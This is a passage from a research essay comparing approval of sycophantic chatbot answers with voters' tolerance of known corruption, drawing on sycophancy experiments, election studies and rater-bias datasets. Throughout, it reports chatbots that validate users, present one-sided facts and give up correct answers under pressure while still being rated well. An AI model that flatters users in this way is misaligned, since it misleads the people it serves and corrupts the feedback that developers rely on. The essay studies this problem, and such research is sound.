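People who like sycophantic advice may accept the harm it does them, or they may not know about it. In the imagined quarrels, the harm was visible in the sense used here, because Reddit users had recognised the bad behaviour from much the same description. But participants didn't know the Reddit users' verdict, and most of those who read a sycophantic reply seem not to have reached it. In the real conflicts, participants knew more about the other person than the chatbot did, but they couldn't see what a franker reply would have said.

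In both experiments, participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as participants described the critical one that way. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, sycophantic advice had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. They apparently took its agreement for an independent opinion. Their approval is therefore better evidence that v was low than that they noticed the harm and gave it little weight.

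The people who tried three chatbots could see that one agreed with them more than the others, but they could not see its longer-term harm, which the researchers detected only by comparing large groups over three weeks. A participant whose social satisfaction had fallen by a fifth of a point could not have noticed the drop or traced it to the chatbot. The majority's preference for the sycophantic version therefore shows that they liked being agreed with, but doesn't show that they would accept a less satisfying social life in return.

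Conlon and Schwardmann didn't tell participants how sycophantic each chatbot was, and participants couldn't see the arguments it left out. The more sycophantic version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but improved their accuracy less, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to what they were losing. In the older preference data, raters could tell when an answer agreed with them, but many would have had to look up whether it was true.

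None of these studies can isolate d, the weight on later harm, because none told people about the harm before they gave their approval. Researchers could isolate it by telling people the results of the three-week experiment and then letting them choose a chatbot for a conversation either now or in a month. The pleasure of the delayed conversation is also in the future, so people who only overvalue immediate pleasure should be less likely to choose the sycophantic version for it. If 50% chose that version for today and 30% for next month, the 20-point difference would come from impatience. The remaining 30% would either accept the harm or not believe in it.

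### Whether users want more agreement than they get

There is only weak evidence that users would prefer chatbots that are more agreeable than current ones. Most of the experiments that found a preference for sycophancy compared it with something less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot. In the quarrel experiments, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and the alternative was instructed to disapprove. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot was an ordinary one with the validation removed.

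In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful.

The researchers tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales. The table shows the results, with ratings given as the difference from the objective version.

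| Version | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly preferred the default version to the objective one and trusted it more, by 0.52 points. But their ratings of the default and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, even though the strongly sycophantic version's accuracy under pressure was about 51 points lower than the default's.

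Participants never saw those wrong answers. The policy questions had no correct answer, so the agreeable versions did no obvious harm in the conversations they rated. Naveed and Fain point out that the result doesn't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. They also can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it, because the instructions changed both.

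The objective version also didn't help people more in a practical task. Another 198 people drafted two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those with objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the default, but an AI model gave the final emails nearly identical grades for quality. However, a short complaint leaves little room for improvement. A business plan with a serious flaw would be a better test.

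Conlon and Schwardmann made the other comparison with a more sycophantic chatbot. Their participants rated it 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary chatbot and 0.03 points less enjoyable, on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker. All these differences are tiny. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised perceived usefulness by 0.18 points, more than twice as much as removing the extra sycophancy.

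The paper suggests that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. This fits its comparison of 54 other models, all of which raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend towards more sycophancy after 2024. The table lists the versions each study compared.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Subject | Preferred |
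|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical | Similar to commercial models | Quarrels | More agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Sycophantic | Personal advice | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | Policy | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Sycophantic | Policy | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | More sycophantic | Economic decisions | Less agreeable, slightly |

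The results are all consistent with users disliking less agreement than the default but not wanting more. Their dislike of less agreement is fairly well established, because three studies found it with different tasks and different alternatives, though they may partly be reacting to a cold manner. For the imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also tested replies in the tone of a close friend. Their published coefficients imply that in this tone the sycophantic reply's lead in likelihood of reuse fell from 0.83 points to about 0.26, and its lead in moral trust disappeared. These estimates are imprecise, and the friendly tone made no clear difference to whether people thought they were in the right.

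The claim that users don't want more sycophancy has weaker support. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, and the default's average satisfaction was already 4.41 out of 5, so a more popular version would have been hard to detect. Conlon and Schwardmann had far more data, but mostly on tasks where people wanted a useful answer and had little pride at stake. No study compared the default with a more sycophantic version on quarrels or other personal troubles, where people seem to value agreement most.

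Equal ratings also don't show that people like the default version best. On one set of survey questions, Naveed and Fain's objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the default 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. Suppose users' ideal is 80% agreement and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it. Dissatisfaction would then be about 635 for the objective version, 69 for the default and 90 for the strongly sycophantic one. An experiment of this size would easily detect the difference between the objective version and the default but would probably miss the difference between the default and the strongly sycophantic version, even though users would prefer a model somewhat more agreeable than the default.

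The ideal may also depend on what people are used to. If every major chatbot tends to side with the user, a balanced one may seem cold, and an experiment lasting a few minutes gives people little time to adjust. In the three-week experiment, people felt increasingly well understood by the neutral chatbot too, although less so than by the sycophantic one.

A developer that makes its model franker should expect worse ratings at first, even if the advice improves, because users dislike less agreement. A warmer tone may reduce the loss, but training on those ratings would push the model back towards the default. Users don't appear to want more agreement either, but this offers limited protection against sycophancy. If they rate the default and a strongly sycophantic model about equally, their ratings do little to stop a model from drifting from one to the other for some unrelated reason. In Naveed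 and Fain's tests, that drift would lower accuracy under pressure from about 60% to 9%, with hardly any change in satisfaction to warn the developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 drew a public backlash for being too sycophantic.

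## What elections show about known wrongdoing

The studies of sycophancy could seldom show that people knew an answer was harmful when they approved of it. Elections can provide better evidence, because researchers can tell some voters about an official's wrongdoing, leave others uninformed, and compare how the two groups vote in a contest that matters to them.

### What a vote on the past can achieve

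Political scientists have two main accounts of what voters gain by retrospective voting, or judging incumbents on their record.

John Ferejohn treated elections as a sanction in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986). In his model, politicians are all alike, and voters see the results of an official's work but not the effort behind them. Voters can still have some control by re-electing only officials whose results meet a standard. If the standard is too high, an official will stop trying to meet it.

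A simplified version with invented numbers shows why voters might tolerate some theft. In it, a mayor can steal up to 10 units in a term and values another term at 6 units. Stealing all 10 and losing the election is worth 10 units to the mayor, and so is stealing 4 and winning. If voters re-elect any mayor who steals no more than 4, the mayor gains nothing by stealing more. If they tolerate only 2, complying is worth just 8 units, so the mayor steals all 10 and leaves office. Voters who knowingly re-elect a mayor who stole 4 units may therefore be keeping theft as low as they can.

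James Fearon argued in 1999 that voters are mostly trying to select good types, meaning politicians who are honest, competent or share their aims. Voting out a mayor who stole money won't bring it back. A voter who thinks politicians differ will therefore use the mayor's record to judge who would govern better next time, and will re-elect a mayor known to have stolen if the challenger looks worse.

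On either account, people can vote for a thief while disliking theft as much as anyone. They may also fail to punish theft they dislike. *The Electoral Consequences of Corruption* (De Vries and Solaz, 2017) divides punishment into three stages: voters have to get the information, blame the incumbent, and act on it.

Some voters never learn of wrongdoing because they don't follow that kind of news. *Red Pill or Blue Pill?*, an experiment in Spain that accounted for people's choice of what to read, found that this choice can explain why scandals have limited consequences. Voters who hear of a problem may not know whom to blame. In a survey for *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* (Chong, De La O and colleagues, 2015), fewer than half of the Mexican respondents knew that mayors were responsible for sewage, clean water and street lighting.

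Voters who want to act on the information usually need others to vote the same way. If 60% of a town wants the mayor gone but splits evenly between two challengers, the mayor wins with 40%. The effect of the information also shrinks at each stage. If half of the voters hear about the theft, half of those blame the mayor, and half of those change their vote, the mayor loses one potential vote in eight.

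### How voters responded to the facts

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery used federal money and publishing the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 first-term mayors eligible for re-election in 2004. It compared mayors whose audits were published before the election with equally corrupt mayors whose audits were published after it.

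They measured corruption by the number of violations in the audit, such as rigged tenders, missing money and inflated bills. In one case, a firm with no construction experience charged R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and also gave the mayor a flat.

Across all the mayors, publishing the audit before the election made no significant difference to the chance of re-election. But it lowered that chance by 7 percentage points, or 17%, where auditors had found two violations, and by almost 14 points where they had found three. These figures imply that about 41% of mayors with two violations would have won without the publicity, and about 34% won with it.

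Local radio strengthened the effect. In places with one station, publishing an audit that found two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points. In places with local radio where the auditors found no corruption, publication raised that chance by 17 points. Voters had apparently expected some corruption and rewarded mayors who did better.

The lottery determined when each audit took place, but not which towns had corrupt mayors or radio stations, so the comparisons between levels of corruption are less reliable than the comparison of early and late audits. Ferraz and Finan got similar results after allowing for differences such as education and political competition. Rival candidates also campaigned on the audits. In the small city of Viçosa, a challenger publicised a damning audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.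 The Brazilian results therefore measure the combined effect of the official findings and the publicity that broadcasters and opponents gave them.

Giving individual voters facts in private seems to have much less effect. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, combined six coordinated experiments, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, each team used leaflets, texts or videos to give randomly chosen voters facts about an incumbent's performance. The researchers had fixed their hypotheses and main analysis before seeing any data and agreed to publish whatever they found.

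In all but one of the experiments, the researchers first asked voters what they believed about the incumbent, so they could tell who would get good news and who would get bad news. Good news changed support for the incumbent by +0.6 percentage points and bad news by +0.4, neither distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for bad news runs from −2.8 to +3.5 points, which is compatible with a small punishment but not with one as large as in the Brazilian audits. The researchers also tried 18,886 combinations of analytic choices, and bad news had a significant effect on votes in only 0.6% of them.

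This is strong evidence that such campaigns rarely change many votes, but much weaker evidence about how people treat wrongdoing that they know about and believe happened. Only three of the six experiments gave voters information about irregular or dishonest spending. The others covered subjects such as legislators' performance and the quality of public services. More importantly, the information had no detectable effect on what voters thought of the politicians' integrity or effort. Voters did learn some of the facts, according to *Meta-Analysis* (Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiments. But if the facts didn't lower their opinion of the politician, they had no new reason to vote differently.

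*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) compared field experiments in real elections with survey experiments about hypothetical candidates. Corrupt candidates' vote share fell by about 32 percentage points in the surveys and about 0 in the field experiments.

Incerti attributes the gap to weaknesses in both methods. People answering a survey may want to look principled, and rejecting an imaginary politician has no consequences for them. In the field, a leaflet may be too weak to have much effect, and some of the people who should receive it don't. Suppose bad news lowers support for the mayor by 10 points among people who take it in, but only a fifth of the recipients do. The average effect is then 2 points, which the six experiments could easily have missed. An informed voter's true response probably lies between 0 and 32 points, but we can't determine where from either kind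 of experiment.

Ordinary elections also suggest an effect somewhere in between. *Why do voters forgive corrupt mayors?* (Muñoz, Anduiza and Gallego, 2016) reviews a study of Spanish municipalities in which accusations lowered the incumbent's vote share by 3 points on average, and by 9 to 12 points if newspapers covered them extensively or the courts stepped in. In the 1992 elections to the US House of Representatives, 80% of the members involved in a scandal survived, compared with 98% of the others. These comparisons lack random assignment, but they involve real politicians and publicity that was hard to miss.

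### Voters who give up

Learning that the incumbent is corrupt can also discourage people from voting. In 2009, Chong and colleagues distributed leaflets in 12 Mexican municipalities about a week before local elections. In 150 voting precincts, the leaflet showed how much of a local infrastructure fund the mayor had spent corruptly. In 300 others, a similar leaflet gave a neutral fact about spending, so the researchers could separate the effect of the corruption figure from the effect of receiving a leaflet.

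The corruption leaflets lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 52%. As a share of registered voters, the incumbent party lost 0.43 points and its challengers lost 0.86. The incumbent party's share of the votes cast hardly changed, because the challengers started with more votes and both sides lost about 2.5% of theirs. Looking only at vote shares would therefore miss the leaflets' effect.

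Chong and colleagues suggest that people took the mayor's corruption as a sign that no politician could be trusted to do better. Challenging parties lost more support where their candidates had been local legislators, who have a particularly bad reputation in Mexico. The effect on turnout was largest, at 7 points, where the leaflets reported that more than 66% of the money had been spent corruptly. But only 2 of the 12 municipalities were in that group, and the leaflets had no clear effect at middling levels of corruption. Mexican mayors also couldn't stand for re-election at the time, so voters could punish only the mayor's party.

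Some electorates may also care more about corruption than others. For *When Do Voters Punish Corrupt Politicians?*, de Figueiredo, Hidalgo and Kasahara distributed 187,177 leaflets during a run-off for mayor of São Paulo in which an interest group had declared both candidates corrupt. Leaflets about the challenger lowered turnout by 1.9 points and raised the incumbent's vote by 2.6 points, while those about the incumbent had no effect on the result. The researchers think the two candidates' supporters gave corruption different weights, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

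### What voters expected beforehand

The same fact can improve one voter's opinion of a politician and worsen another's, depending on what each already believed. If a voter believes that the mayor has misused 50% of the town's funds and an audit then puts the figure at 20%, the voter will think better of the mayor, even though the audit proves that money was misused.

A simple way to model this is to treat the voter's new estimate as a weighted average:

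new estimate = w × audit figure + (1 − w) × earlier estimate

The weight w is the voter's trust in the audit. With w = 0.8, the new estimate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50%, or 26%. A voter who thinks the challenger would misuse 40% would vote against the mayor before the audit and for the mayor after it.

A neighbour who expected the mayor to misuse 5% and the challenger 10% would instead raise the estimate for the mayor to 17% and switch to the challenger. The two changes cancel out, so a researcher who averaged over both voters would find that the audit had no effect. If the first voter suspected that the auditors were working for the mayor and gave the audit a weight of only 0.2, the new estimate would be 44% and that voter would stay with the challenger.

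Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of model in one of the six experiments that Dunning and colleagues combined, giving Mexican voters information from audits before municipal elections. They found that voters rarely punished incumbents they already believed to be corrupt. In the official election results, the information increased the incumbent party's vote share, though by less where the audits had found more wrongdoing.

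Prior beliefs probably don't explain why the six experiments together found so little effect. Dunning and colleagues analysed good and bad news separately, so their effects could not cancel out, and found no sign that people responded more strongly when the facts were further from what they had expected. But the Mexican team had not asked voters about their beliefs in advance, so its division into good and bad news was cruder than the others'.

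### Why informed voters forgive

Political scientists call it "implicit exchange" when voters tolerate a politician's known wrongdoing in return for benefits the politician delivers. Brazilians say of such politicians *rouba, mas faz*, "he steals, but he delivers". In the approval rule, the voter notices the harm, but the gain b is larger.

Muñoz and colleagues tested implicit exchange and two other explanations in an online survey of 1,500 people in Catalonia. Respondents read a news story about a mayor from a party they favoured. In the story, a judge had accused him of corruption over a park contract. The contract had gone without a public tender to a company that allegedly paid bribes, and the cost had risen from 4.5 million to 9.5 million. The researchers varied the rest of the story and asked respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to vote for the mayor.

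| What the researchers varied | Version that favoured the mayor | Other version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| His record in office | Good: 2.32 | Poor: 0.86 | 1.46 |
| His party's reaction | Called the accusations unfounded: 2.11 | Regretted his behaviour: 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Earlier mayors, from other parties | Also corrupt: 1.06 | Clean: 1.01 | 0.05 |

A good record nearly tripled the likelihood of voting for the accused mayor. Muñoz and colleagues conclude that good performance can compensate for dishonesty. That is plausible, but their experiment had no version without an accusation. A good record presumably wins votes for honest mayors too, so the experiment can't show how much of the penalty for corruption a good record cancels. It does show that people still care about a mayor's record after an accusation.

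Some evidence of the same exchange exists outside surveys. Muñoz and colleagues cite research on Spanish mayors which found that voters were lenient mainly about corruption that also boosted the local economy, such as illegal building.

Voters can make an implicit exchange without being selfish. Suppose a mayor steals €100 per resident but brings in projects worth €300 to each, while an honest rival would steal nothing and bring in €150. Every resident is €50 better off with the thief. A voter who cared equally about every resident would also choose the thief, because the people who lose the money also benefit from the projects.

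Support roughly doubled when the party called the accusations unfounded. Respondents may have thought the opposition had invented them. If so, they weren't forgiving wrongdoing, because they didn't believe it had happened. Loyalty to their own party may also have contributed.

The third explanation was that people forgive corruption when they think every party is corrupt. The experiment couldn't test this properly because the story people read hardly changed what they believed. Among those who read that the earlier mayors were clean, 70% still said afterwards that corruption in the town affected several parties, compared with 79% of those who read that the earlier mayors were corrupt.

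Voters may also react differently to corruption that affects them personally. Klašnja, Tucker and Deegan-Krause (2014), in *Pocketbook vs. Sociotropic Corruption Voting*, used data from Slovakia to separate the effect of experiencing corruption, such as having to pay a bribe, from the effect of believing it is common in society. Personal experience generally mattered more. Beliefs about society became important when a credible anti-corruption party drew media attention to corruption. This looks like the difference between harm to self and harm to others in the approval rule, with a low *a*. But someone who has paid a bribe is also much surer that corruption exists than someone who has only heard about it, so *v* differs as well.

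Finally, voters often seem short-sighted. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters with a low d, who care little about later harm, would behave this way, but so would voters who forget what happened early in a term, or who never notice the preparation because prevented floods don't make the news.

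### How far raters and users resemble voters

Most lessons from elections are only inferences when applied to AI feedback, because studies of raters and users have tested very few of them. Elections also differ from AI feedback in several ways that affect which lessons are likely to hold.

| | Voter | Paid rater | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | An incumbent with a record, and rivals whose conduct in office is a guess | Usually two answers side by side | Often a single answer |
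| Frequency | Every few years | Many times a day | Whenever the user feels like it |
| What they judge | A whole term | One answer | One answer or a whole conversation |
| Personal stake | A share of the benefits and the costs | Pay | The benefit, and sometimes the harm |
| Need for allies | Yes | Usually no | No |

The last row matters a great deal for training. In a two-way election, a fall from 60% to 55% doesn't change who governs. In the earlier two-answer example with β at 0.1, the same fall in the preference for the harmful answer cuts the rate at which the model gives it from 86% to 45%. A rater who objects to a harm needs no majority, because each objection lowers the score of the harmful answer a little. (Bonuses for agreeing with other raters bring the problem back.)

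The null result for leaflets is therefore less discouraging for developers than it sounds. The six experiments can't rule out that bad news lowered support for incumbents by 2.8 points, a change that would decide few elections. It isn't known whether informing raters would have the same effect, but if it did, it would lower the preference for the harmful answer from 60% to 57.2% and the model's rate of giving that answer from 86% to about 67%.

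Prior beliefs probably affect single ratings more than preference pairs. A user who has come to expect several invented references in every answer may be pleasantly surprised to find only one, and press the thumbs-up. Suppose people score each answer by its quality minus what they expected. When they compare two answers from unnamed models, they subtract the same expectation from both, so it changes their rating of a single answer but not which of the two they prefer. If this inference is right, a developer whose model used to be bad will get flattering ratings for a while, and a fall in ratings may only mean that users have started to expect more.

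Voters can excuse a corrupt mayor by believing that the challenger would steal as much. Raters who see both answers should not have this excuse, because they can check whether the other answer is harmless. Seeing both helps only if one of the answers is both harmless and useful.

Raters are more like people in survey experiments than real voters. A rater who rejects useful but harmful advice loses nothing, just as a respondent who rejects an imaginary mayor doesn't lose the roads that mayor might have built. Incerti's comparison suggests that raters will punish visible harm more severely than users who want the advice. The same caution applies to studies in which people play a role or say which answers they *would* accept. An auditor could test this by showing raters the pairs that users have already judged, with no instruction about how to weigh harm. If 40% of the raters and 65% of the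 users chose the harmful answer, ratings from people with nothing at stake would poorly predict how users behave.

Implicit exchange has some direct support in AI feedback, at least for raters. Under InstructGPT's evaluation instructions, raters could favor a slightly harmful answer in low-stakes cases if it was much more helpful. For users the evidence is only suggestive, since many of the answers that Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred to refusals may have hurt nobody. Exchange should also be easier when a single thumbs-up covers a whole conversation, since a user can forgive one bad paragraph for the sake of twenty good ones, much as voters forgive one corrupt contract in a four-year term.

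Accepting known wrongdoing in return for a benefit is more worrying when AI users do it than when voters do. A corrupt mayor's road serves the same people whose money he stole, but a user who gets help poisoning a neighbour's tree keeps all the benefit while the neighbour bears all the loss. Ferejohn saw a related danger in elections. If voters judge an official only by what they each receive, the official can play them off against one another. They keep more control if they all judge by how the community has done.

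Users who rate only their own answers are in the position that Ferejohn warned about. Suppose ten shopkeepers on one street each ask a chatbot for fake reviews attacking the other nine. Each set of reviews benefits the shopkeeper who asked for it by 3 units and harms each of the others by 0.5 units. All ten give their answers a thumbs-up, so the positivity rate is 100%. But each has gained 3 units and lost 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, a net loss of 1.5 units. No amount of this feedback would reveal the problem, although a rater who judged the whole street's interests could.

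The Slovak finding suggests that users will rate an answer lower if it hurts them than if it hurts a stranger. In the Claude study, users who had apparently acted against their own values gave low ratings, which is weak evidence that users mark down answers that hurt them. There is no comparable evidence on harm to strangers, who are seldom part of the conversation and so can seldom object.

Users may also assign blame differently from voters. Voters have to decide whether a bad road is the fault of the mayor or the national government. A user whose message ends a friendship has to decide whether to blame the chatbot for writing it or themselves for requesting and sending it. Some users in the Claude study regretted not having listened to their own intuition, which sounds more like blaming themselves. Users who blame themselves may leave the thumbs-up in place. Paid raters have less trouble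 with blame because their task is to judge the answer, whoever asked for it.

Doubts about the accuser, like those voters have, should matter less when people can see the harm on the screen themselves than when someone has to point it out. A user may dismiss a warning from a rival company or a hostile newspaper as readily as the Catalan respondents dismissed accusations that their party had called unfounded, but raters have more reason to go along with a correction from their employer.

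Short memory can't explain much of the approval that people give within seconds of reading an answer. But users may share voters' tendency to reward relief over preparation. A chatbot that helps someone recover lost files will probably get higher ratings than one that persuaded the same person to make a backup. Training on those ratings would then teach the model to help after something goes wrong rather than warn people beforehand. This is a guess based on elections, and the studies of AI feedback described so far don't test it.

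The Mexican leaflets suggest that news of a harm could lead users to stop rating a chatbot without changing its positivity rate. Suppose 80 of 100 users would approve of the chatbot's answers and 20 would disapprove. If the news leads a quarter of each group to stop leaving ratings, the developer receives 60 approvals and 15 disapprovals, and the positivity rate is still 80%. Users can leave as easily as voters can stay at home, while paid raters usually have to choose one answer or the other. An auditor who wants to know how users reacted to a known harm should therefore count the people who stopped rating or using the chatbot, as well as the ratings.

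## Telling individual judgement from group loyalty

A voter who forgives a corrupt mayor because he built good roads is making a personal trade-off, and should be equally willing to forgive a mayor from another party who built equally good roads. A voter acting out of party loyalty forgives only the mayor from their own party. In the approval rule, the trade-off depends on the gain b, and loyalty depends on g, which may be negative when the wrongdoer belongs to the rival side.

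It's impossible to tell from a single approval whether it reflects individual judgement or group loyalty, so the evidence has to come from comparing how people judge the same wrongdoing when different sides commit it.

### Partisan voters and undemocratic candidates

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, made this comparison with 1,691 Americans in 2018. Each respondent made 16 choices, each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates' party, personal details, and positions on one economic and one social issue. In some contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The opponent's profile instead included something neutral, such as having served on the committee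 that sets the legislature's schedule.

One to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of respondents had correctly identified these practices as undemocratic. So most of those who voted for such a candidate knew they were accepting something undemocratic, unless they overlooked the practice in the candidate's list of attributes.

An undemocratic position cut a candidate's support from 50.0% to 38.3%. The table covers only contests between a Democrat and a Republican.

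| Who took the undemocratic position | Support when both candidates were neutral | Support after the undemocratic position | Fall | Share of supporters lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate from the respondent's party | 63.1% | 54.8% | 8.3 points | 13.1% |
| Candidate from the other party | 37.0% | 24.4% | 12.6 points | 34.1% |

Only about one in eight respondents who supported their own party's candidate abandoned that candidate for undemocratic conduct, compared with one in three of those who supported the other party's candidate. The last column exaggerates this double standard because the other party's candidate had fewer supporters to lose. In log-odds, the measure also used for preference pairs, the penalty was 0.34 for a candidate from the respondent's own party and 0.60 for one from the other party, or about 43% smaller for their own. In Graham and Svolik's model, which also accounts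 for the candidates' policies, it was 48% smaller, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to about 60%.

Stronger partisans were more lenient. Independents who leaned towards a party abandoned its undemocratic candidates in large enough numbers to defeat them. People who identified with the party split about evenly, and most strong partisans still supported them.

Some of this may be exchange rather than loyalty, since voters can use a party label to infer policies that the researchers didn't list. Contests between two candidates of the same party are more informative because that party wins whatever the respondent does. Even in these contests, respondents punished undemocratic candidates from the other party more than those from their own.

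But the harm fell on different people in the two cases. A Democrat who closes polling stations in Republican areas hurts Republicans, and a Republican who closes them in Democratic areas hurts Democrats. Someone with a low *a* but no group loyalty would also object more to the version that hurt their own side. So the experiment shows that partisans apply a double standard, but not how much of it comes from *g*.

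The penalty also shrank in more realistic contests. When Graham and Svolik kept only contests between a Democrat and a Republican who differed on policy in the usual direction, the penalty fell from 11.7 points to 3.5, and the confidence interval included zero.

They found a similar pattern in a real election. On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most absentee voters had already returned their ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted the next day. In the 87 precincts they studied, the assault reduced Gianforte's support among election-day voters by about 3.6 points. Their estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016, and none where Republicans had won about 76% of the vote. These results are for precincts, not individuals,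 and only nine precincts had favoured Democrats, so the study provides little evidence about whether Democrats would have forgiven their own candidate.

### What a rating task removes

Graham and Svolik's respondents knew each candidate's party, and in most contests they knew that abandoning their own party's candidate would help the other party. A typical rater compares two answers about a bathroom stain or a break-up message. Neither answer belongs to a party, marking one down doesn't help a rival side, and the rater often doesn't know which model wrote each answer. The election results are therefore not evidence that 87% of these raters would still favor a harmful answer.

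Loyalty to a model can distort single ratings and comparisons between named models, but even strong loyalty shouldn't distort a choice between two answers from the same model, because it raises both equally. Suppose a user is so fond of one chatbot that any answer it gives gets a g of 2. A harmful answer with a gain of 3 and a felt harm of 4 would have a surplus of −1 from any other source, but from this chatbot it has a surplus of 1 and gets a thumbs-up. If the same chatbot also offers a harmless answer that would have a surplus of 0 without loyalty, loyalty raises that surplus to 2, and the user still prefers the harmless answer.

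Loyalty to the *content* of an answer doesn't cancel in this way. If one answer defends the user's party and the other criticises it, only the first benefits from that loyalty, even when nobody knows which model wrote which answer.

### Raters' politics and backgrounds

Raters from different groups can disagree about harm for reasons other than group loyalty. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords.

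More conservative raters tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.44), as did raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57). Squaring these correlations suggests that political leaning could account for about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and racist beliefs for about a third, though the two overlap. The choice of raters can therefore change harm labels considerably, even if everyone follows the same instructions.

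These raters were probably not excusing a harm they recognised, and someone who thinks a post is harmless can approve of it without group loyalty. The researchers also didn't vary who raters were told had written each post, which is how they could have detected loyalty. The results for African American English come closer to showing loyalty, because conservative raters found those posts more toxic and the dialect suggests which group the writer belongs to. But raters may have disliked or misunderstood the dialect itself.

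*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records in unusual detail who gives AI feedback, but it has a similar limitation. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, rated the answers of 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about subjects that divide the participant's community, so disagreement was likely.

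The models' rankings depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people varied a lot. People from different groups also asked about different things. But raters still disagreed when the question was the same, as when seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

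A believer and an atheist who disagree about such an answer may each be judging it honestly. We could attribute either judgement to group loyalty only if we knew that the person would have judged the same words differently from another source. PRISM can't provide that evidence. Its listed demographic questions also cover religion, ethnicity and country but not political party.

The dataset does show why group differences matter even without loyalty. When the researchers simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone, non-white Americans tended to be worse off than when a representative group of 100 chose. No model was the first choice of more than 45% of American participants, even when it competed with only three others. Most feedback can't be examined this way. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project that uses PRISM to personalise models, points out that few datasets link preferences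 to detailed profiles of the people who gave them.

### Political slant and political agreement

If people reward answers for taking their side, the effect should be most obvious on political questions. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, who assessed the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the researchers hid the models' identities, so the judgements couldn't reflect the models' reputations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

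In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about the research, Hall reports that partisans favoured their own side slightly. Republicans and Democrats each gave answers slanted towards their own party higher marks for quality than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher marks to answers without a slant. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an AI that echoes their politics.

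That conclusion depends on what people mean by "unslanted". A rater may see an answer as neutral because they agree with it, so high marks for neutral answers may partly reflect agreement.

People do seem to make this mistake. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control. Participants first gave their views and then talked to a chatbot. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no special instructions, one told to validate their beliefs, or one told to challenge them. People preferred the agreeing chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Short conversations with the agreeing chatbots also made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them.

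These users approved of a one-sided chatbot, but they apparently didn't recognise that it was one-sided, so they can't have been knowingly excusing it. Rathje and colleagues attribute the users' more extreme attitudes to the chatbot's one-sided selection of facts, and their enjoyment to its validation. Users can feel validated at once, but they would have to know the subject well to notice which facts were missing.

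It is also unclear whether people liked having their party's position defended or liked being told that they were right. For most partisans the two coincide, so the useful test is people who disagree with their party. A Republican who wants stricter gun control would prefer a chatbot that defended the usual Republican position if he were motivated by loyalty, but one that agreed with him if he wanted validation. Comparing only chatbots that agree or disagree with each user can't separate these motives.

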